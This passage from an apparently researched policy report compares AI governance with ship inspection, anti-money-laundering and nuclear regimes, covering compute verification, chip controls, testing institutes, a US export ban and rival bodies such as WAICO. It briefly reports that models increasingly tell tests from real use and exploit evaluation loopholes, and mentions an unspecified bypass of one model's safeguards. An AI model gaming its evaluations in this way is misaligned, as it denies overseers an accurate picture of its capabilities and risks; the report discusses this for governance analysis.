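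The effect on legislation is clearer. In 2000 and 2001, the FATF put 23 countries and territories on its first blacklist, and all of them had changed their rules enough to leave it by 2006. The Philippines passed its first law against money laundering on 29 September 2001, a day before the FATF's deadline. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that countries on the later lists were more likely to adopt laws that met the FATF's standard on terrorist financing. She attributes much of this to pressure from financial markets.

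These laws have done much less to stop money laundering. In a 2022 review of its own regime, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate ratings for how effectively banks and other businesses prevented laundering. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

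The FATF's standard requires firms that set up companies for clients to establish who their customers are. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms complied by sending them more than 7,000 emails, posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Reminding firms of the rule did not make them more likely to follow it.

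The FATF also treats powerful countries leniently. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list. The evaluators raised the grade in 2024, after a new American law required companies to report their owners. A year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from that requirement.

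An AI regime could easily have the same problem. A government can pass a law on testing frontier models in a few months, but it may take years to hire people who can tell whether a test is any good. An international body that graded only the laws would report high compliance while dangerous models passed weak tests. Port inspectors avoid part of this problem because they examine the ship as well as its certificate.

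### The common sequence

The successful cases had the same four parts, though their order varied. A few states started without the rest, a standard set out what companies had to do, law made it legitimate to impose the standard on outsiders, and a chokepoint made refusal expensive.

| Case | Who started | Standard | Legal basis | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe ships | Fourteen European countries, 1982 | Treaty annexes and classification rules | SOLAS and MARPOL, already in force | European ports |
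| Single-hull tankers | The United States alone, 1990 | Double hull | American law, then MARPOL | American ports, later most others |
| Money laundering | G7 and partners, 1989 | Forty recommendations | UN conventions and Security Council resolutions, mostly later | Banks that handle dollars |

A coalition can therefore start before a treaty exists, as the FATF largely did, or revive a treaty that states ignore, as the Paris group did. For AI, the first route looks more realistic in 2026, because no treaty in force covers frontier models. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have not yet written the testing framework they promised, and they have no chokepoint comparable to the dollar.

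The FATF also shares the burden of enforcement among countries. One of its recommendations requires them to apply extra checks against a blacklisted country when the FATF calls for them, and a government that doesn't risks a worse evaluation of its own. In their plan for certifying states, Trager and colleagues suggest the same rule for AI. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI with uncertified states. Punishing a violator normally requires states to act together, but under this rule it would happen unless they acted together to prevent it.

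### Chips, cloud computing and market access

AI has several possible chokepoints, but none of them works exactly like a port or a bank.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | When it applies | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign port | Coastal states | At every visit | Use ports that don't inspect |
| Dollar payment | The United States and its banks | At every payment | Use other currencies, cash or cryptocurrency |
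| Advanced chips | A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere | When someone builds or expands a data centre | Stockpile, smuggle or make chips |
| Cloud computing | Mostly three American companies | While a developer rents computers | Own a data centre |
| Access to a large market | The government of that market | When a developer offers a model there | Sell elsewhere or use the model internally |

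Cloud providers are the closest match to banks. A developer that rents computers depends on its provider every day, so the provider could check the developer's identity and cut it off for breaking the rules. In 2024 the US government proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. But several leading developers own their data centres, so this check would not cover them.

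Chips are harder to replace than cloud services, but suppliers mostly lose control over them once they are sold. A shipowner, by contrast, has to keep returning to port for as long as the ship trades. To get similar repeated control, suppliers would need a way to monitor or disable chips after delivery.

Restricting market access works well against a company that wants foreign customers, but does little about a model that a company uses only for its own research or one whose weights anyone can download. Trager and colleagues point out that running an advanced model takes far less computing power than creating it, so many more people could use a stolen or published model than could have trained it.

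The United States controls most of the chokepoints in this table. It helped create the FATF and started the move to double hulls, but it opposes new global institutions for AI. The Paris Memorandum shows that Europeans can enforce rules without American leadership when ships need European ports. Europe's AI market is probably its best equivalent to those ports, but an American developer could delay its European release and still earn most of its revenue at home. That would cost less than keeping a tanker out of Europe for its whole working life.

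Ship safety also improved through disasters. The Titanic, Amoco Cadiz, Exxon Valdez and Erika disasters each led governments to accept rules they had resisted or neglected. States could learn this way because even a terrible accident left the rest of the world able to respond. The worst harms from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can shut down, may leave governments no chance to correct the rules afterward.

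The comparison is weakest when a state trains and uses a model at home. SOLAS generally covers only international voyages. In December 1987 the Philippine ferry Doña Paz collided with a small tanker on a domestic route, and more than 4,000 people died in the worst peacetime disaster at sea. No foreign port inspector had a reason to board either ship. A government with its own chips, electricity and engineers could likewise develop a frontier model without foreign help, and an accident with that model might harm people in other countries. Other states could check whether the model was safe only if that government let them inspect it or they found another way.

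## Checking compliance and making breaches costly

A state that breaks an AI agreement in secret gains more than one that leaves openly. In the ten-state model, a state that leaves the full coalition gains 31.5, even though the other nine respond by cutting their own safety effort. If it only pretends to comply, the other nine continue at full effort and its gain rises to 40.5. A penalty deters secret cheating only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds that gain. The penalty must therefore exceed 81 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 405 if it is 10%, which is about eight times what the state gets from full cooperation. Few governments would believe a threat that large, so an agreement with weak detection will probably fail however severe its stated penalties are.

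Laws and treaties can give inspectors the right to enter sites and can authorise penalties. Standards specify what to measure. Coalitions can supply inspectors and intelligence, and withhold things that violators need. The nuclear regime has combined all three for decades.

### Nuclear safeguards

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every party without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material. The state declares what it has. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, fit seals and cameras, and compare their measurements with the state's accounts. The agency's technical rules define how large a discrepancy matters, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

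The coalition is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of 48 countries that sell nuclear technology. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the next year seven supplier countries began meeting to agree on export conditions. Since 1992 the group's rule has allowed sales of reactors and fuel to countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if the buyer accepts IAEA inspections of all its nuclear activities. No treaty created the group, but its condition refers to the treaty's inspections, so a buyer knows how to qualify. The group made one large exception in 2008, when, under American pressure, it allowed sales to India, which keeps its military sites closed to inspectors.

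Checking declared sites is not enough. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. States then negotiated an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though each state decides whether to accept it. Intelligence from a few governments can also reveal sites that inspectors don't know about. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders disclosed a hidden enrichment plant near Qom, Iran.

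The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections. An AI agreement would have to inspect the leading powers first, so the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. The first strategic arms reduction treaty, START I, let each side keep inspectors permanently outside certain factories, where they could check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

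### What happened when states cheated

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security agreements, including how each dealt with states that did not comply.

| Agreement | Inspections | Problem | How it came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | By the IAEA | Iran's secret nuclear work | An exiled opposition group, 2002 | UN sanctions, then a deal in 2015 |
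| START treaties | By each side of the other | Russia refused to resume inspections | The United States saw it directly | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | By its own organisation, the OPCW | Syria kept using chemical weapons | International investigations | Loss of some membership rights in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | A Soviet programme with over 50,000 staff | Defectors, from 1989 | No formal penalty |
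| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | None | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Members saw it at meetings | Members could not expel Russia |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that robust verification is essential. The five cases they chose cannot prove this, and states under inspection also cheated. In the Iranian and Soviet cases, people with inside knowledge, rather than inspectors, exposed the programmes. But after Iranian exiles revealed theirs, the IAEA could go to Iran and check, while the ban on biological weapons gave nobody a right to enter a Soviet laboratory. Inspections and whistleblowers therefore work best together, which makes the Paris Declaration's promise of confidential channels more useful than it may look.

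Detecting a breach doesn't ensure a penalty. The IAEA and the OPCW can refer serious cases to the Security Council, but Russia used its veto there to protect Syria. The United States and China also have vetoes, so this route would fail against the two states that matter most for frontier AI. Governments also hesitate to use the powers they have. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the target cannot refuse, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

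Penalties also lose their effect if compliance does not end them. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors were still confirming that Iran complied. Iran then reduced its compliance as the sanctions grew. Agreements between two powers do not depend on the Security Council, but disputes over other issues can undermine them. Russia gave Western support for Ukraine as its main reason for suspending New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026.

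### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a single kind of weapon. They add that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies build most of it, that experts disagree about the danger, and that it changes quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, for example by showing that a policy that worked for uranium would not work for AI.

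The nuclear analogy is reasonable for chips and data centres but poor for trained models. Chips are physical objects, like uranium, and somebody has to make, ship and power them. They also have few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But a thief can copy a trained model in hours, and the owner still has the original.

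Another objection is political. One of the studies Hatz reviews argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers became vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of AI.

### What inspectors could check

The table applies to a state that wants to evade an agreement. A company under the law of a cooperative state has fewer ways to hide.

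| Subject | Works in 2026 | Only proposed | What a determined state could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellites can spot large sites | Foreign inspectors and regular usage reports | A medium-sized site in an ordinary building |
| Chips | Sales records and customs checks | A register of every advanced chip, with random audits | Smuggled or home-made chips |
| Large training runs | Developers' reports, compulsory for some models in the EU | Automatic checks on what chips are doing | A run at a known site, disguised as customer service |
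| Model evaluations | Mostly voluntary tests before release | Compulsory tests under a treaty | A stronger model that it uses only internally |
| Security | Private audits and certificates | Government checks against common security levels | Weaknesses, and thefts of its own models |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports in the EU and California | A shared system among governments | Failures that affect nobody abroad |

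The proposed checks are most promising at sites that a state has declared. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly selected chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which would help with China's concern about exposing confidential models. If a data centre secretly diverted 1% of its 100,000 chips, an auditor who challenged 300 chips would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the diverted ones. But challenges at this site would not reveal a second, undeclared data centre.

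A state could hide that second site much more easily if it were content to stay a few years behind the frontier than if it were trying to lead. Belfield describes 10²⁶ computing operations as an emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. A run of that size would take about 96 days on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With cooling, the chips would need around 40 megawatts, which many commercial data centres have. Belfield thinks a run 2,000 times larger is possible by 2030. It would need about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, and the site would be easy to find by satellite.

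Satellites also cannot show what the computers are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. A threshold based on computing power will cover fewer dangerous models over time if developers learn to train equally dangerous ones with fewer operations. Belfield accepts that such breakthroughs, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken the whole approach.

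Domestic law could supply some of the missing information, but the United States now collects less than it did. When Belfield wrote, an order by President Biden required American companies to report large training runs and data centres to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if they intend to offer the models in Europe.

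Security is harder to check between rival states. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. An inspector who tests a laboratory's defences also learns how to get past them. Hatz cites a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex technology required a lot of trust for much the same reason. Allies could inspect one another's laboratories, but rivals would probably have to accept more limited checks.

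Incident reporting depends heavily on where the failure happens. California requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a regulator may never learn of one that stays inside the developer's laboratory. When a failure reaches someone else's computers, as in the intrusion at Hugging Face, the victim can report it too.

### The network of AI institutes

Governments have gone furthest in testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AISI, 2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*,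 members confirmed the new name and a narrower mandate after meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

The American institute, CAISI, hosted that meeting. CAISI (2026) says it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. China is not a member of the network.

The network has run three joint testing exercises:

- In November 2024, members tested one model on two platforms, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from Britain. The report by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes concentrates on method, including how differences in procedure affected the results.
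- The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders. The testers found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English.
- The third exercise, which members published in July 2025, covered AI agents, systems that can plan and use tools. It tested for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, according to Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

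The first exercise addressed a basic requirement for enforcement, which is that institutes get consistent results. If they don't, a developer can dispute a failing grade. In July 2026 the network published its first best-practice guidance on automated tests of language models, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), which covers how to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose suitable tests. The Paris Declaration gave the network a role in making results comparable, and the Government of the Netherlands' text also includes a promise of a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results.

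Better procedures will not fully solve the problem of models that behave differently when tested. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so passing an evaluation may be less informative than failing one.

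The network also has no legal right of access to models. Its members can test any model the public can download, but they need the developer's permission to test one before release, and the developer may need its own government's approval. The United States, where most leading developers are based, is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

Britain's hold on this access proved fragile in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to the institute. An American official said that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that the developers were "American companies". In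 October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request.

The United States relies on voluntary access too. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. But the executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the order's own early-access scheme. The order doesn't mention testing, and it was unclear whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's work.

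The EU has a stronger position. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A similar British law would have given the institute a legal right to access that did not depend on the White House's goodwill, though it would still not cover a model that a developer kept out of Britain.

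### Chip controls

Export controls let a few governments act without inspecting anyone. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting countries, would be the natural place to agree on them, but it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists, forcing other governments to impose controls outside the arrangement.

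The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan joined it the following year. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own control list in 2025. The US Commerce Department relaxed its policy in January 2026, saying it would consider licences case by case for chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 while continuing to refuse the most advanced ones. In November it moved to tighten access again.

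Chip smuggling is substantial, but nobody knows its exact scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one data centre, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in three weeks, but they were probably scattered among many buyers. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, in part by relabelling them with the name of a fake company.

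The same month, Nvidia announced optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in. It could help honest customers show that they still have their chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Belfield proposes a register that would give each advanced chip a unique number and record every change of owner, followed by random audits. This would show which dealers could not account for their stock, though it would not stop a determined buyer.

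China has also found substitutes. SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei with older Dutch machines bought before the controls tightened. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei processor and found a component that TSMC had made for another Chinese customer. Chinese developers can also use chips in other countries through cloud services. The controls have probably still reduced the computing power available to them, since the United States has about five times China's share of the largest AI supercomputers. Part of that gap would exist anyway, because American companies have spent heavily on data centres.

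A more basic problem with using the controls to enforce safety rules is that they give Chinese laboratories no reason to work more safely, though they may slow that work. A laboratory cannot regain access to the best chips by passing a safety test or opening its data centres, whereas a country that wants a reactor from the Nuclear Suppliers Group can qualify by accepting inspections. Suppliers could change this by publishing conditions for restoring sales, although many American officials want to limit China's AI capabilities whatever its safety record.

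### Cutting off access to models

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to finished models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 12 June that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had sent Anthropic a letter imposing controls on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign locations and foreign persons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cited an American official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

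The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the letter gave no details. It disputed the danger, arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces the government's concern to a report by Amazon researchers.

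The ban came days before the G7 summit at Evian in France. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources who said leaders had discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The EU wanted access to Mythos to study its implications. No European bank had the model, although experts feared attackers could use it against banks. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that the French president led talks on the exemption. The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination on advanced AI, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), but the exemption remained under discussion.

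The US government then relaxed the ban on its own terms. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some trusted partners, in a letter seen by Reuters (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). After a review, it lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved, so the European requests had not yet succeeded.

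The episode shows how quickly access to models can work as leverage. A ban on chips may take years to affect a developer, but users around the world lost access on the day this letter arrived. This leverage lasts only while customers depend on the developer's computers, so it would not work for a model that users had already downloaded. A government that expects another ban also has reason to look for a different supplier.

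The June ban also cut off countries that had broken no rule and had no published standard to meet. A shipowner whose vessel fails a port inspection, by contrast, knows which defects to repair. A trusted-partner scheme could offer similar clarity by giving access to countries that protect model weights, test models to a common standard and report incidents. Three months after the ban, the American programme was still far from that, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty among companies that wanted to join.

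## When the three tools work against one another

In the ten-state example, each state has a net gain of 4.5 if all ten adopt the same testing method. If they split into two groups of five with incompatible methods, each state still gives up 4.5 to adopt a method but gains only 4 from its four partners, a net loss of 0.5. All ten would then have been better off with no standard, even if both methods were good.

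Wi-Fi came close to a split like this. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there must use a Chinese security standard called WAPI, and foreign manufacturers could get the encryption method only by working with certain Chinese companies. The United States objected, and China suspended the rule in 2004. In 2006 the members of ISO and IEC rejected WAPI and adopted the security standard that most of the world already used. China later required phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI anyway, so manufacturers built both standards into their phones.

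Running two full sets of tests for an AI model's biological and cyber risks would take up scarce experts and delay its release, and regulators would struggle to compare the results, whereas a phone can support two security standards at little extra cost. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a private discussion in July thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

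### Forum shopping and postponed laws

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is likely to give the answer one wants. When several bodies cover the same subject, a government can choose the one with the least demanding requirements.

The US Food and Drug Administration once accepted foreign drug trials that followed the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code. In 2000 the association tightened its limits on giving patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists. It relaxed them slightly in 2002, but in 2008 the agency dropped the declaration and adopted requirements close to a guideline that regulators and drug companies had written together. The new requirements had no comparable limit on placebos. The agency objected partly because the association could change the declaration in ways that conflicted with American law.

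Forum shopping is easy in AI, because a government can join several bodies that require almost nothing and still appear to be cooperating.

A voluntary code can also give a government a reason to postpone a law. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the European Commission held off legislating to see whether they would. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams. The EU then set a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, and the industry met it two years early.

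The carmakers' promise probably delayed the law by several years, but governments began recording the emissions of every new car to check on the promise, and the later law relied on the same kind of monitoring. A code is less likely to replace a law if the government announces that it will legislate unless the code achieves a stated result by a stated date, a condition the Seoul commitments lack.

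### When binding and voluntary rules conflict

In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, the legal scholars Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack (2010) describe three ways in which binding and non-binding rules can relate to each other. They are alternatives when governments choose one instead of the other, and complements when one supports the other, as the EU's Code of Practice supports the AI Act. Shaffer and Pollack's main contribution was to show that the two kinds of rules can also be antagonists, when states use one to weaken or change the other.

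Food standards show how the tools can work against one another. The standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission were only advisory until 1995, when new WTO rules began to protect governments that followed them. That year the Commission considered standards for growth hormones in beef, which the United States allows and the EU bans. The Commission usually worked by consensus, but it adopted these standards by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada won a WTO case against the EU's ban in 1998, but the EU kept the ban and accepted trade penalties.

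The link to trade law gave the food standards more force, but it also made them much harder to agree on. The same could happen to ISO's AI committee if governments start to rely on its standards in trade disputes. Trade lawyers would then scrutinize the work of experts who now argue about the best way to run a test.

According to Shaffer and Pollack, whether the tools work against one another depends mainly on whether powerful states disagree about who should bear the burdens, and whether each has its own forum to turn to. When those states broadly agree, a voluntary standard can fill in a treaty's details or prepare the way for one, but when they disagree, each side promotes the text that suits it.

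By this reasoning, a test of whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon is a good candidate for cooperation between the United States and China, since both would suffer if the terrorists succeeded. Access to chips and models is a poor candidate, because what one side gains the other may lose.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

States that dislike the existing rules can also build a new institution to contest them. In *Contested Multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) call this competitive regime creation. Guey and colleagues apply the idea to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025.

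Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Hungarian university site Ludovika notes that India and the EU's member states did not join.

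China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to its published decision. Three days later, Xinhua quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that China was the first to ratify it and that there were now 38 founding members. He also said China would keep working to get the organisation operating, so the organisation has no record to judge yet.

The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). It creates a Council of member states, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can grant observer status, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

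The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) explains that at least two-thirds of the members must attend a Council meeting, and that they decide by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 could then pass a decision. Neither China nor Russia could block it alone. Magliveras expects that these rules may cause problems in the organisation's early stages.

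The powers members can exercise through these votes look modest. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these involves inspecting a developer or penalising a state.

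WAICO's work on standards could still matter a great deal. It could help countries that seldom attend ISO meetings to adopt ISO's standards and propose changes to them. It could instead write its own standards, and its members could then face the problems of having two competing sets. Trade law might favour WAICO's standards over those of a closed coalition of democracies, because China says more countries are welcome to join WAICO, but WAICO has no recognised activities in standardisation yet.

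### An empty position on the map

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues tried to work out what made WAICO different. They coded fifteen AI instruments and bodies from public documents, scoring each principle 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how much emphasis it received. They then calculated an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A second scale measured how widely a body admits members, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. The table gives seven of the fifteen results.

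| Instrument or body | Entry | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | Any state | 1.00 | +1.5 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | 0.40 | −1.5 |
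| EU AI Act | Regional | 0.33 | −2.0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation was both open to any state and built around an agenda of sovereignty and development. The only existing instrument that combined the two was China's own 2023 initiative, which is a declaration. They argue that this gap best explains why China is creating WAICO.

The index makes the gap look clearer than it is. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO. UNESCO is also only half a point from the Chinese initiative, a difference that a single coding decision could erase. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the documents differently and that they did not formally test whether separate coders would agree. They also compared a founding statement for WAICO with negotiated legal texts for some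 of the others, and early statements tend to be broader.

A simpler finding from the same data is more convincing. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies gave development the highest emphasis, while six of the other seven did. Many governments want help with computing power and training more than they want rules for models they do not build. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the UN's consultation before its Global Dialogue in July. Most other groups ranked safety first.

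Guey and colleagues also made three predictions, and the membership so far mostly supports them. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries, and it has. They expected no political conditions for joining, and the published accounts of the agreement mention none. They expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 on human rights and democratic values, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

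Observers disagree about how seriously to take the new organisation. Some participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said it was mainly for show and had few African members. The claim about membership looks wrong, since ten of the first 29 signatories were African. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, published warnings that WAICO competes with Europe for influence, but it also judged China's leadership more aspirational than effective so far. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow there, questioned whether WAICO's main role is to set norms. China's emphasis on practical cooperation with poorer countries supports her doubt.

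Guey and colleagues find it most plausible that WAICO will become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on positions and take them to the UN. That would do little harm to existing safety work and might give it wider support. The risk is greater if members start using WAICO's texts to justify ignoring tests written elsewhere.

### Pax Silica

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten new partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

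Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department then offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects. One plan is for a platform that checks where shipments of chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs. It will start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities and may later expand to other members.

Faster customs clearance is a club good, and it could gradually turn Pax Silica from a loose group into a bloc. Companies would have a reason to buy from suppliers that the platform recognises. Once they had rearranged their supply chains, a member that left would lose more than it would have at the start. Suppliers outside the group would look for other customers, and the two sides would trade less with each other. Each would then have fewer goods to withhold from the other in a dispute over safety.

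Pax Silica could also help with safety, because records of where each chip went would supply part of the register that Belfield proposes for detecting smuggled chips. But members would have to decide to use the records that way, and the group's purpose so far has been to secure supply. Many members also want reassurance that they will keep access to American models after the US government's June ban on Anthropic's, so they are unlikely to press Washington hard about testing.

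China presents WAICO as a partnership that helps countries build their own AI rather than an exclusive club. Several participants in the July discussion feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two camps. A government that sees it this way may reject a sound test because the other camp wrote it.

States can still join both camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later and endorsed the Call for Control in September. Belonging to both Pax Silica and WAICO is a sensible way for a country like Kazakhstan to keep its options open, but it would become difficult if either group required its members to use a particular supplier or standard.

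### What overlap is good for

Overlapping institutions also have advantages. Changing forums, for example, can raise standards as well as lower them. In the 1990s, UN arms talks, which required consensus, failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a ban in 1997. More than 160 states joined, although the United States, Russia and China did not, and several countries near Russia have recently left.

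A rival institution can also push an older one to improve. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. The older agency expanded its own work on renewables, and the two agreed to cooperate in 2012. Falling prices for solar and wind power would have encouraged some of these changes anyway.

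How much AI governance benefits from overlapping institutions depends on whether they do different jobs. *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025), the largest mapping study, coded more than a hundred institutions. According to Guey and colleagues, it found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The study covered relations among the institutions but not their values, and it ended before WAICO took shape.

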